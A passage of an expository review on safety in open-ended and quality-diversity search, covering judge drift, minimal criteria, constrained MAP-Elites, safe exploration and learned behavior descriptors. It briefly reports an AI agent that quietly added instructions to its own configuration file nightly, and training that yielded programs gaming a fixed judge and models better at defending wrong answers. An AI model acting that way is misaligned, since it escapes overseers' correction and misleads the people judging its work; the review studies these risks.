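The condition also uses the same observer state on both sides, so it treats the judge as unchanged while the artifacts change. In practice, she watches the search as it proceeds, and by the twentieth artifact she may expect a harm of only 0.08 from it and approve it. She may have learned that such artifacts are safer than they look, or she may have watched the search approach it in small steps that never seemed worth stopping. Small steps can also go entirely unnoticed. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, an AI agent that set up a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file.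 Two weeks passed before anyone noticed that its behavior had drifted.

### What could anchor the judgment

A search program can preserve a person's early judgments by recording her first choices, or by training a surrogate model on them and never updating it. The model's standards won't shift with familiarity, but it also can't learn, so it would have missed every fault that Shankar's participants discovered only while grading. The search can also exploit the model's fixed blind spots. The two-test reward in Wen's experiment was a frozen judge of this kind, and training produced programs that satisfied it without being correct.

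Fresh judges haven't followed the search, so gradual exposure hasn't lowered their standards. The listeners who rated DarwinTunes loops from all generations side by side were close to fresh judges. The mix of generations matters because newcomers who see only recent artifacts will soon be judging them against one another. But fresh judges also lack what others learned by following the search. Someone who opens a mathematics textbook at the last chapter may find it worthless because she skipped the others. Unprepared judges may also rely more on surface appeal. Nobody in Wen's study judged the same question twice, yet convincing wrong answers still misled participants.

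Delayed review gives people time to check more than the surface. The correct answers to the story questions came from people who had no time limit, and Costello and colleagues found that corrections after the conversation could undo its effect. But a delay may not restore people's original standard, because what they have already seen affects how they judge what comes next. The search also keeps producing new artifacts from the one under review. A program could prevent this by keeping each artifact out of the archive until its review is over, but then the search could move no faster than its reviewers.

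A person can also write down why she accepts or rejects each artifact, so that if her verdict later changes, she or someone else can see whether the reason has changed too. But the same words can stand for different reasons. All of Shankar's participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model shouldn't list Nike at all, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The tool gave both the same test, which suited only the second. Some good choices, such as keeping an alien face that later turns into a car, may have no reason that anyone could state at the time. Requiring people to justify every choice would also favor artifacts that are easy to defend in words, whether or not they are good. The models in Wen's study, for example, became better at defending wrong answers.

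In the dots experiment, the group shown a constant mix of dots kept a steady standard, which suggests a more modest approach. A program might mix a constant share of old artifacts, including clearly bad ones, into each screen without identifying them or breeding from them. If the person starts to accept ones she used to reject, the program can detect the change and ask her about it. The old artifacts would take up some of her already scarce attention. With 5 of them on a screen of 15, she would see a third fewer new ones in each generation.

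## Can minimal criteria and hard constraints keep a search inside allowed regions?

A person can write down a condition once and have the program apply it to every artifact, which avoids the drift that comes with judging them one by one. The simplest such condition is a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail test that an artifact must pass to reproduce, with no reward for exceeding it. Suppose a robot has to walk 5 meters. Robots that walk 6 meters and 30 meters are equally eligible to reproduce, and one that walks 4 meters has no offspring. An objective that rewarded distance would favor the robot that walks 30 meters and pull the whole population toward longer walks.

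### Novelty search with a floor

Minimal criteria began as a fix for novelty search, which worked poorly when robots could wander out of the maze. *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (Lehman and Stanley, 2010) proposed minimal criteria novelty search, which gives a robot a novelty score of zero if it fails the criterion and its usual score if it passes. In the earlier worked example, the robot that stopped at (4,4) scored 5 and the one at (1,1) scored 1. If (4,4) is outside the maze and the criterion is to stay inside, the first robot's score drops to 0 and the second becomes the better parent. In two maze experiments, this method found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or a search that rewarded progress toward the goal.

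Lehman and Stanley also intended the minimal criterion to suggest a different way of seeing evolution. Every living thing has to survive and reproduce, and natural history consists largely of new ways to do that. On this view, evolution is more like tinkering within a constraint than competing to be the best.

The method fails if no robot passes at the start, because every robot then scores zero and the program chooses parents at random. If one random robot in 10,000 meets the criterion and each generation has 250 robots, the first success will take about 40 generations on average, and a harder criterion could take impractically long. Researchers can run a separate search for a starting robot that passes, or begin with an easy criterion and make it harder as the population improves. Both bring back some of the goal-directed search that the criterion was meant to replace.

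### Mazes and solvers that test each other

*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) does not use a novelty score. Its program evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of robots that try to solve them. A robot may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one robot solves it. The program repeatedly makes altered copies of robots and mazes, then tests the new robots on the mazes and the new mazes on the robots. It keeps the ones that pass and removes the oldest members of each population to make room.

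A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes through them, and the mazes became more complex as the run continued. The program had no archive of past behavior, and nobody had to choose a behavior descriptor, which is one of the harder choices in novelty search.

But if a robot has to solve only one maze, every robot could qualify on the same easy one. *Diversity preservation in minimal criterion coevolution through resource limitation* (Brant and Stanley, 2020) addressed this by treating each maze as a limited resource. Suppose five new robots can all solve maze A, and two of them can also solve maze B. Without a limit, all five qualify through A. If each maze can qualify only two robots, the two that can solve B qualify through B, and two of the others qualify through A. The fifth is left out, and its line can qualify only through a descendant that solves a different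 maze. This limit kept the populations diverse without measuring how different their members were. Other extensions let the mazes grow without limit and evolved robot bodies together with their controllers.

Humans contribute very little to this process. Someone decided that mazes should be solvable and that robots should solve them, and from then on the two populations set the standard for each other. Sheth and colleagues suggest, only as a research direction, building safety constraints into this kind of coevolution. For example, a robot might have to get through a maze without hitting a wall. That would add a human standard that doesn't change as the populations evolve.

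### How strict should the criterion be?

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, hypothesize that no evolutionary process can be open-ended without a minimal criterion. The criterion must be nontrivial, by which they mean that meeting it requires some interaction with the world. This implies that the process must start with an individual that already meets the criterion, as the first cell on Earth did. They propose three further conditions. New individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion, as trees did for giraffes. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how to interact with the world. And the way the program represents individuals must not limit their size or complexity.

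Chromaria is a simulated world built to test these conditions. Its creatures are colored shapes that move around, pick a spot and try to plant themselves there. If a creature's colors are close enough to those on the ground, it stays permanently and can reproduce. Creatures don't compete, because every one that plants itself successfully gets a turn.

The 2014 experiment tested only the second condition. In some runs the creatures couldn't sense one another, so a planted creature gave later ones no new place to plant. In these runs, the variance in the creatures' positions averaged 380 in one world and 625 in another, compared with 1,273 and 1,579 in normal runs.

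Two years later, *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) tested the criterion itself by varying how closely a creature had to match the ground. The program sorts pixels into eight colors and adds up the differences between each color's share of the creature and its share of the ground. For a creature that is half magenta and half blue, on ground that is 40 percent magenta, 30 percent blue and 30 percent white, the total is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. This creature passes under the moderate setting, which allows a total of up to 1, but fails under the strict setting, which allows 0.4 on the same scale. The forgiving setting allows 2, the largest total possible, so it rules out little more than creatures that share no color with the ground.

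Soros and colleagues ran 20 worlds at the moderate setting and 10 at each of the others, for 350,000 reproductions each. They sorted the creatures into 216 color bins and counted how many each run ever filled. They also counted how many separate clusters the breeding population formed at any one time.

| Criterion | Match required | Bins filled during a run | Separate clusters, average | What happened |
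|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 51 | 1.34 | Very little change |
| Moderate | 87.5% | 178.5 | 2.24 | Steady, coherent change |
| Forgiving | 75% | 216 | 8.59 | Widest range of behavior |
| None | none | 216 | 12.16 | Chaos, then a standstill |

The surprising result is in the bottom row, where every creature could reproduce whatever it did. The population eventually lost even the ability to ask to plant, and crashing into walls became common. This happened in all ten runs. Selection maintains only what the criterion requires, so with no criterion, mutations wore the behavior away. Chromaria's design explains part of the standstill, because only creatures that ask to plant can change the environment. Still, an extremely loose test was enough to prevent the decay.

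The top row matters more for containment. The strict criterion kept the population near its original magenta and blue, but it did so by nearly stopping the search. A strict criterion can also be hard to recognize from its pass rate. In the runs that had a criterion, including the strict one, the share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled over time, because the population got better at passing. Most artifacts can pass even a strict test if the search has converged on a small region that suits it.

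All this evidence comes from one artificial world, and the people who proposed the hypothesis designed that world. *Biomaker CA* (2023), a project that grows simulated plant life on a grid, notes that it is unclear whether Soros and Stanley's conditions are necessary or sufficient, and that they come with no reliable procedure for meeting them. Other researchers have applied the hypothesis in other settings. *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023) starts from the idea that even when robots hunt and flee from one another, they must have to pass an explicit behavioral test to reproduce before open-ended evolution can emerge.

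### Keeping the failures as parents

Under a minimal criterion, designs that fail do not reproduce. A common alternative in constrained search is to keep them in a separate population and breed from them too. Designs that satisfy the constraint are called feasible, and the rest infeasible. Feasible designs compete on performance, while infeasible designs compete on how little they violate the constraint. Each new design is assigned to a population by whether it satisfies the constraint, regardless of which population its parents came from.

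Infeasible designs are worth keeping because they can be stepping stones to allowed ones. The allowed region may consist of disconnected parts, and a search that can't pass through the infeasible space between them will stay in the part where it started. The best allowed designs also often lie at the edge of the region, where a slightly infeasible parent is as close to them as a feasible one.

Constrained versions of MAP-Elites store both feasible and infeasible solutions in each cell. Suppose a robot's motor must not get hotter than 80°C. Each cell keeps the fastest robot that meets this limit and, separately, the robot that exceeds it by the least. The archive starts with one short robot that has a speed of 4 and runs at 70°C.

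1. A copy comes out tall, with a speed of 7, and runs at 95°C. It is 15 degrees over the limit, so it takes the infeasible place in the tall cell.
2. A copy of the tall robot has a speed of 6 and runs at 86°C. It is slower than its parent but only 6 degrees over, so it replaces it.
3. A copy of that robot has a speed of 5 and runs at 78°C. It is feasible and takes the other place in the tall cell.
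4. A copy of the feasible tall robot has a speed of 8 and runs at 84°C. At 4 degrees over, it replaces the robot from the second move.

| | Fastest feasible robot | Infeasible robot with the smallest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tall | speed 5, 78°C | speed 8, 84°C |
| Short | speed 4, 70°C | empty |

Throwing out every overheated robot would have eliminated the ancestors of the only feasible tall one. But the method needs a constraint that artifacts can break by degrees, because with a pass-or-fail test the program can't rank failures by how close they are to passing.

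Some level-design tools for games use the same scheme, and a broken level does no damage. It would be a strange way to handle artifacts that are dangerous in themselves, because the program would deliberately store forbidden artifacts and breed from them. It would also favor those closest to passing the test, which would be the first to get through if the test had a small error.

### When checking is the harm

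Three of the four new robots in the example overheated, which the program detected by running them. Overheating does no damage in a simulation, but with real robots it could burn out three motors. Minimal criteria novelty search has the same problem, because a robot that leaves the maze gets a score of zero only after it has left.

Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem selective discovery, and ask how a search can find desirable artifacts without ever evaluating catastrophic ones. They propose a benchmark based on an earlier experiment in which MAP-Elites evolved images. Each cell in that experiment was a category that an image classifier could recognize, and an image's score was the classifier's confidence that it belonged there. In the benchmark, the search has to find a high-scoring image for each cell on a desirable list and must never discover one for any cell on an undesirable list.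 It can control only which cells it breeds from. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest choosing those cells by how the categories are related in meaning. For example, a search that should find strawberries but not rifles might avoid breeding from pictures of other guns.

They also propose a simpler version for novelty search, in which the goal is to discover as many new robot behaviors as possible without ever evaluating one that hits a wall. Their paper reports no runs of either version.

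The image version is a good test because its failures are harmless, so researchers can count them. Lines of descent in MAP-Elites often pass through distant parts of the map, so some of the best routes to a desirable cell may go through an undesirable one. Comparing runs with and without the second list would also show how much avoiding undesirable cells hinders the search.

It is hard to show by testing that a search will never cause a catastrophe. Ecoffet and colleagues ask what it would take to guarantee safety at a given level of confidence. Suppose a search makes n evaluations without a catastrophe. If each evaluation had the same independent chance p of causing one, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n. So after 1,000 clean evaluations, a person can be about 95 percent confident that the chance is below 0.3 percent. A chance of 0.3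 percent would still mean an average of 300 catastrophes in the next 100,000 evaluations. Even this bound is too optimistic for an open-ended search, because later artifacts differ from the ones already tested and the chance doesn't stay the same.

Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks to arise when a behavior that was fine in simulation fails in the real world, so checking artifacts in simulation first may not be enough. Because testing on physical robots is slow, they suggest running the search in a crude simulation and using a more accurate one to stand in for reality. Their example is POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with agents that learn to cross them. Researchers could change some of its physical constants, or rebuild the courses in another physics engine, and see which agents still cope. If a constraint holds in the first simulation but fails in the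 second, it may also fail on a real robot, but holding in both doesn't prove that it will hold on the robot.

Simulation helps only if the harm comes from running the artifact. A robot's gait can't break anything until a robot uses it, but the design for a dangerous virus is a risk as soon as it exists in a file someone could copy. For artifacts like these, the program would have to predict the problem before it finished generating the design.

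### Staying close to what is already safe

To help predict problems, Sheth and colleagues propose a research direction in which exploration is limited to within a distance ε of known safe behaviors. The novelty measure would then have to account for how close an artifact is to breaking a constraint as well as how different it is from earlier ones. They point to several existing techniques for rejecting or penalizing unsafe behavior. One uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction, so a program can skip testing any artifact whose margin extends into the unsafe range.

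As a simplified example of this kind of caution, suppose a robot walks at 1 meter per second with a load of 40 on its weakest joint, which breaks at 100. The engineers know that the load changes by at most 50 for each extra meter per second, so the robot can safely go 60/50 = 1.2 meters per second faster. At 2.2 meters per second they measure a load of 80, which allows another 0.4. At 2.6 the load is 95, which allows another 0.1. The joint never breaks, but the steps shrink as the load nears the limit. Suppose also that speeds between 3 and 4 would break the joint, while above 4 the robot changes to a run that puts less load on it. This search will never discover running. A search that kept infeasible parents might have crossed that range and found running, but it would have broken some joints on the way.

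The guarantee depends entirely on knowing how fast the load can change. Engineers may know this for a joint, but the equivalent for a program is much less clear, since changing one character can turn a working backup script into one that deletes files. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could estimate novelty and risk for complex or language-based artifacts, but the safe region would then be only as reliable as those estimates.

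It also matters whether the safe region can grow. If the search must stay within a distance ε of the behaviors that people approved at the start, it will probably run out of new things to find. If each newly approved behavior extends the region, a hundred steps can take the search 100ε from where it started, and the approver's standards may drift along the way.

Sheth and colleagues also propose complexity or novelty budgets, which would limit how quickly artifacts change from one to the next, so that people have a chance to keep up. If each program may be at most 2 percent longer than its parent, programs can be about seven times as long as the original after 100 generations and about 52 times as long after 200. A fixed ceiling would stop this growth rather than slow it, but the search would then no longer be open-ended by Soros and Stanley's fourth condition. Length is also easy to count,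 but a short program can be much harder to follow than a long one.

Sheth and colleagues did not test any of these ideas. They argue that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. That may well be true of a search that already works, but it doesn't seem to hold everywhere. In Chromaria, removing the last constraint also ended the novelty. That constraint had nothing to do with safety, but the result suggests that adding a constraint to a very permissive search can give it more novelty over time.

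### A floor without a direction

If the test is accurate, a minimal criterion guarantees that every parent in the search meets it. But the criterion applies to each artifact separately, and Sheth and colleagues warn that components which are each well aligned with human values can still interact in harmful ways. It also doesn't make artifacts understandable, unless the test checks for that. And because the search doesn't reward artifacts for exceeding the criterion, a person can use it to exclude artifacts but has hardly any way to steer the search toward the ones she would most like to have.

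A criterion can still influence where a search goes, though perhaps not in a way anyone intended. In the 2014 experiment, the normal runs in the magenta world consistently ended with rings of growth, in which mostly black creatures surrounded the center. No such creatures existed at the start, and Soros and Stanley say this outcome could not necessarily have been predicted. To help separate such regularities from luck, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while, splitting it into several copies, continuing each copy with different random numbers and measuring how far apart they end up. If the copies tended to end up in the same place, people could use low-compute trial runs to learn where a criterion leads before relying on it.

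## Who should choose the dimensions along which a search diversifies?

The behavior descriptor does much more than a minimal criterion to direct a search, because novelty search and quality-diversity search both spread out along the features it measures. Suppose a MAP-Elites archive has two cells for these three walking robots:

| Robot | Gait | Final position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hops | Left | 5 |
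| B | Hops | Right | 3 |
| C | Shuffles | Left | 4 |

If the cells represent how the feet touch the ground, the archive keeps A and C, neither of which can reach the right. If the cells represent where the robot ends up, it keeps A and B, both of which hop. Sorting by foot contact suits a robot that may damage a leg and need another way to walk, while sorting by position suits one that has to navigate.

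Grillotti and Cully (2022) point out in *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* that researchers have used the same six-legged robot in both ways. They ran both searches in simulation and then sorted the resulting archives by a third feature, the final orientation of the robot's body. Neither search had found any way for the robot to end up on its back, although the robot could do so.

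### Dimensions picked by a designer

Most designers choose a few features they can name and write code to measure them. *LoongFlow* (2025), a system that evolves programs, gives code length and cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program) as examples. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for what an agent should observe and what should earn it a reward. The search's two dimensions are the number of observed quantities and the size of the reward code. A run tests only 30 candidates and fills 15 to 20 cells, which is enough, according to the paper, to stop the search from repeatedly refining one design.

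Choosing features by hand takes expertise and can miss important relationships, as *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) notes about searches for sounds. In a simulated game of air hockey, for example, the obvious descriptor for a shot is where the puck stops. With that descriptor, a direct shot and one that bounces off three walls count as the same if the puck stops in the same place, so the archive may keep only one of them.

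### AURORA

Cully (2019) proposed an algorithm called AURORA in *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors*. It learns the descriptor from raw data about what the robot did. In air hockey it works like this:

1. The program tries random arm movements and records the puck's position at 50 moments, which makes 100 numbers per shot.
2. It trains an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, on these records. One network compresses the 100 numbers to two, and the other tries to restore the original 100 from those two.
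3. It uses the two numbers as the descriptor and runs an ordinary quality-diversity search.
4. After a while it retrains the autoencoder on everything in the archive, recalculates every descriptor and sorts the archive again. If two shots now have nearly the same descriptor, only one stays.
5. It continues the search with the new descriptor and repeats the fourth step at longer and longer intervals.

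Retraining can also stretch or shrink the whole space, so a fixed minimum distance between archived artifacts would stop making sense. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, adjust that distance d at every iteration:

d ← d × [1 + K(n − N)],

where n is the number of artifacts in the archive, N is the number the designer wants, and K is a small constant. With K = 0.000005 and N = 10,000, an archive of 12,000 raises d by 1 percent, which makes it harder for new artifacts to get in.

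Cully compared AURORA with a search that used the puck's final position. He measured how many places the puck could reach and how much of the table its routes to each place covered. The two searches scored about the same. A version of AURORA with simpler, linear compression did slightly better than both.

The 2021 experiments added a maze and the six-legged robot, for which the raw data was a picture taken from above. In all three tasks, AURORA covered nearly as many final positions as a search that measured position directly. It also found more varied routes for the puck, although those shots used more energy. In some runs, it found ways to roll the six-legged robot onto its back. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found that AURORA performed only very slightly worse than MAP-Elites with a preset descriptor.

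In the 2022 study, Grillotti and Cully gave AURORA the full record of the robot's joints and body instead of a picture. It again found behaviors that left the robot on its back. But on every feature they checked, AURORA covered less than a search designed for that feature. So a designer who knows what kind of variety she wants should measure it directly, and AURORA is more useful when she doesn't know.

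### Learning dimensions from judgments of similarity

People often can't name the features that make two pictures different, but they can say which pictures look alike. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use such judgments to learn a descriptor. A judge sees three artifacts and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. The program already has a list of numbers describing each artifact, and it learns how to combine them into two coordinates. If the judge picks the second artifact, the penalty is

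max(0, m + D₁₂ − D₁₃),

where D₁₂ and D₁₃ are the distances from the first artifact to the second and third, and m is a margin. With m = 1, D₁₂ = 3 and D₁₃ = 2, the penalty is 2. It falls to zero once the second artifact is closer than the third by at least 1. The program collects judgments four times, at the start and after 10, 25 and 50 percent of the run, because the random artifacts at the start say little about the better ones that come later.

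Ding and colleagues tested this on a robot arm and a maze. They measured the percentage of positions that each search ever found, and the percentage still represented in its final archive.

| Source of the descriptor | Arm, found | Arm, kept | Maze, found | Maze, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA, best of four versions in each column | 63.2 | 20.3 | 46.7 | 23.7 |
| Judgments collected only at the start | 62.7 | 34.1 | 37.9 | 24.4 |
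| Judgments collected during the run | 77.3 | 59.9 | 51.3 | 27.2 |
| Position itself | 79.5 | 79.5 | 52.7 | 52.6 |

The researchers simulated the human judgments with a program that compared positions, the same feature they then used to score the results. AURORA did not have this information. The experiment therefore shows that a search can recover a known feature from comparisons, but not that human judgments make good descriptors. Real judges also make mistakes, and when the researchers reversed 20 percent of the judgments for the arm, the share of positions kept fell from 59.9 to 37.9 percent.

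A test with an image generator came closer to human judgment. For each of 100 prompts, the search produced 2,000 images and aimed for a varied set of 400. Each run used 10,000 similarity judgments from a model trained on people's answers. One person would need 42 to 67 hours to make that many judgments at the pace of participants comparing app screens in the study of personalized interfaces.

Paid workers then compared samples from this search with samples from a baseline, which generated 2,000 random images and kept the 400 that best matched the prompt. The workers judged the search's images more diverse in 66.7 percent of comparisons and the baseline's in 24.8 percent. They preferred the search's images in 58.4 percent and the baseline's in 31.9 percent. For the prompt about an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most workers found the search's images more diverse, but more than half preferred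 the baseline's.

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a similar method and reports that its descriptors fit people's requirements much better than those learned from data alone.

### Naming dimensions in words

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, let a designer describe a dimension in plain language and have a language model do the measuring. In one task, the search produced short stories about a spy and a politician, and the dimension ran from horror to romance:

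1. The program shows a language model a few stories from the archive and has it write a similar one.
2. It asks a second model whether the new story is romance or horror. The probabilities the model gives to the two answers determine the story's place on the dimension.
3. It asks in the same way whether the story is a good one about a spy and a politician, and uses the answer as the quality score.
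4. It files the story by the usual MAP-Elites rule.

Bradley and colleagues compared the new method with four baselines, including one that reused a fixed prompt with three handwritten examples and one that selected only for quality. They added up the best quality score in each cell, and the new method clearly beat all four. But the language model supplied both the quality scores and the positions.

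The human evaluation was less favorable to the new method. Six people, all co-authors or colleagues, rated the texts without knowing which method had produced them. Each set had five texts, and two people read each one. The combined score for quality and variety was 0.772 for the new method and 0.767 for the fixed prompt, which is practically a tie. The other baselines scored between 0.606 and 0.696. The fixed prompt's texts averaged higher on quality alone, at 4.13 out of 5 against 3.90 for the new method.

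The same readers' judgments better supported using the model to sort texts into categories. The model chose the same category as a reader 73 percent of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers chose the same category, the model also chose it 82 percent of the time, or 95 percent when that category wasn't "neutral".

In another test, GPT-4 wrote and judged poems in five genres and five tones. The search scored 130, against 76 for 200 unrelated poems, but it left some combinations of genre and tone empty, including limericks. Bradley and colleagues then had the program choose a genre and tone at random for each rewrite. This did about as well as asking for new poems of random genres and tones, and better than that with an older version of GPT-4. Once someone can name a dimension, a capable model may be able to produce variety along it on request, with little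 need for a search.

### Foundation models as designers

In newer systems, foundation models (large, general-purpose models such as language models) help choose the dimensions as well as measure them. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) has a language model write the descriptor code for a robot gripper. The model proposes four relevant moments, such as the gripper's first contact with an object, then writes functions that extract information at those moments. A person can read the code before the search starts, which isn't possible with an autoencoder's two numbers.

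*EliteReplay* (2026) applies the idea to database queries. A model describes the strategy of each verified solution in one sentence, builds a vocabulary of approaches from these descriptions, and assigns new queries to these approaches. The model is instructed to describe the structure of the computation and never the wording or formatting. This is sensible, since two queries that differ only in layout would otherwise look like two discoveries.

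A model can also decide directly whether an artifact is new. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, a language model compares each candidate with its nearest neighbors in the archive. The archive grew throughout the run, but the average distance in meaning between its entries changed little after about 100 evaluations. A likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the model kept admitting distinct ideas from a region the archive already spanned. The average distance doesn't show whether these were useful refinements or small variations on the same few ideas.

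### Can a person read the axes?

Hand-picked, named dimensions are the easiest to understand, but readers can infer more from a name than the dimension measures. Bradley and colleagues found that equal steps in the model's probabilities did not correspond to equal changes in the text, so they made one cell at the extreme end of the scale only 0.005 wide and another 0.3 wide.

An autoencoder's dimensions are unnamed and may not correspond to anything a person cares about. It learns to reconstruct the raw data, so it tends to keep whatever varies most. Suppose the data records only the brightness of each robot's room, which varies evenly from 0 to 10, and how high the robot lifts its feet, which varies independently and evenly from 0 to 1. If the autoencoder can keep only one number, leaving out brightness adds about 8.3 to its average squared error, compared with about 0.08 for foot height.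 It will therefore keep brightness, and the search will collect robots in differently lit rooms.

Judgments of similarity can correct this, since people would ignore the lighting. They also produced some dimensions that people could interpret afterwards. For pictures of a bear in a national park, one axis ran roughly from large bears to small ones and the other from rocky landscapes to green ones. But the results depend on the judge. For pictures of a city center, the search produced day and night scenes with little other visible variety, probably because the model standing in for people didn't generalize well to cityscapes.

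### What readable axes leave out

A person may fully understand both axes of an archive and still miss what all its artifacts have in common. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. A writer would have cared about their interaction, but it wasn't one of the dimensions.

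One remedy is to add dimensions during the run. Bradley and colleagues started some searches with one dimension, either genre or ending, and added the other halfway through. These searches covered the combinations of genre and ending significantly better than searches that kept one dimension throughout, and came close to those that had both from the start. However, the researchers already knew which dimension to add, and noticing that a dimension is missing is harder than adding it.

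Learned dimensions can reveal possibilities that the designer hadn't considered, such as the robots on their backs. These discoveries can also be unsafe, since a real robot might break in the fall. Named dimensions carry a related risk, because a quality-diversity search tries to fill every cell. If a designer sorted chemicals from harmless to toxic, the search would also look for the best toxic ones unless she excluded those cells.

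### When the axes move

A hand-picked axis keeps its meaning throughout a run, but the meaning of an axis learned by AURORA can change completely. Suppose the early robots all walk straight ahead at different speeds, so the autoencoder's one number records speed. If the archive later fills with robots that turn, the number may record direction after retraining. Two robots that walk straight at different speeds would then have the same descriptor, and the archive would keep only one of them. A person who had learned to read the axis as speed would also misread the new archive.

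The shape of the space can also depend on the order of discovery. In the maze, AURORA's two-number version gave very different descriptors to some robots that stopped close together. When Grillotti and Cully trained an autoencoder from scratch on the same robots, the map became much more orderly. Coverage also fell when updates were too rare, because much of the archive could change between updates and the next one could then change many descriptors at once.

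A program can avoid drift by freezing the axes. For text and code, *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) fits a two-dimensional map of meaning to 1,000 samples per task and uses the same map in every run. For code, it adds readable features such as length and whether a program is recursive. But if the search moves far from those samples, the map may no longer separate the new results. In the robot-arm experiment, collecting judgments only at the start gave much worse results than spreading the same number over the run. Ding and colleagues kept using the old judgments when they added new ones, which should limit how far the axes move.

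A person can inspect a search along different dimensions from the ones that guide it. Grillotti and Cully let AURORA search along its own dimensions and then sorted its archive by position, foot contact and orientation. A safety reviewer could sort an archive by any feature she can measure, and could choose the feature after the run. But she would see only what the archive had kept, so she would also need a record of the artifacts that the program threw away. In the maze experiment with similarity judgments, the search found 51.3 percent of the positions, but its final archive held only 27.2 percent.

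## How do designers and quality-diversity search share control of game levels?

People usually set the dimensions of a search before the run and then wait for results. Some tools for designing game levels let the designer change the dimensions at any moment and edit the levels by hand. Researchers call this mixed-initiative design because a person and a program both propose changes to the same artifact. Liapis, Smith and Shaker compare it to a conversation between colleagues. Mixed-initiative design gives people more direct control than interactive evolution does. A level designer can draw the wall she wants, whereas a Picbreeder user who wanted a wider mouth usually had to wait for one to appear among the offspring.

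### A session in the Evolutionary Dungeon Designer

The Evolutionary Dungeon Designer is a tool for building dungeons out of rectangular rooms. Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues (2019), in *Empowering Quality Diversity in Dungeon Design with Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites*, added a version of MAP-Elites that runs while the designer works. A session with a room of 13 by 7 tiles might go like this:

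1. The designer paints walls, treasure and enemies onto the room's 91 tiles. She can lock any tiles that she wants every suggestion to keep.
2. She picks two dimensions from a list of five and decides how finely to divide them. Suppose she picks symmetry and similarity to her own room, with five steps each, which makes 25 cells.
3. The program alters copies of her room and sorts them into cells. A copy that differs from hers in 9 tiles has a similarity of 82/91, or 0.90. Half of a room's quality score depends on where the enemies and treasure are, and the other half on the layout of corridors and chambers.
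4. A grid beside her drawing shows the best playable room in each cell. A dungeon counts as playable if the player can reach every open tile. The program also breeds from unplayable rooms, in a separate population, but doesn't show them.
5. She can keep drawing, swap a dimension or take a room from the grid. If she takes one, it replaces hers and becomes the new target for the search. The program keeps its archive and continues from there. If she swaps a dimension, the program sorts its existing rooms into new cells.

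Each axis here has a name and a formula and changes only when the designer changes it, whereas AURORA's axes could change meaning without anyone asking for it.

The 2019 paper did not include a user study. A follow-up, *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (2020), extended the list to seven dimensions. It ran the search without people and measured how much of the range of all seven each kind of search covered.

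| Search | Coverage across all seven dimensions | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 22% | 0.92 |
| Two dimensions at a time | 36% | 0.89 |
| All seven dimensions | 52% | 0.78 |

The search for quality alone stopped finding new rooms after 13 generations. Using all seven dimensions gave the widest coverage, but with five steps each they make 78,125 cells, too many for anyone to look through. Two dimensions make a grid of 25, which is easy to take in, but the designer then mostly sees the kinds of variety she asked for. For example, when symmetry wasn't one of the two dimensions, the search explored few highly symmetric rooms.

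### Suggestions while sketching

*Sentient Sketchbook* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2013) presents an earlier tool for drawing strategy-game maps, in which players start from bases and collect resources. As the designer draws, the tool checks that players can reach everything and offers up to 12 alternatives, all descended from altered copies of the current map. Six come from searches that each maximize one property, such as how hard it is for players to find each other's bases. The other six come from novelty search, which measures the distance between two maps by counting the tiles that differ.

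Five professionals used the tool in their own time and made 24 maps. They took an average of 58 actions per map, so the 22 suggestions they accepted made up less than 2 percent of their actions. Some had planned the whole map beforehand. One wanted to re-create a map from an old game. Others disliked suggestions that changed the number of bases, or found that the program returned a messier version of a symmetrical design.

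When they did accept suggestions, they usually did so late. In ten sessions they used one as a finishing touch, to break up a regular pattern or raise a score, and in three they used one early as a rough draft. Novelty search supplied half of the suggestions but only 6 of the 22 they accepted, and they mostly chose those when they wanted a big change. One participant, who had first complained about the lack of symmetry, said later that "the tool starts pushing you to places you didn't really consider".

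### Sharing the archive with a community

Baba Is You is a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. Lining up "flag", "is" and "win" means that reaching the flag wins the level. Charity, Khalifa and Togelius (2020) built *Baba is Y'all*, a website where anyone could make levels for the game by hand, with an evolutionary program, or by switching between the two.

The site's archive works like MAP-Elites, sorting levels by which of nine kinds of rule are active at the start and which are active at the end. That gives 18 yes-or-no features and 2¹⁸, or 262,144, cells. The site shows users combinations that nobody has made yet and invites them to make levels with those combinations. A level can enter the archive only after a person or the site's automatic solver has solved it. Charity and colleagues chose not to let the evolutionary program fill the archive unattended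 because it might produce many levels that were impossible or no fun.

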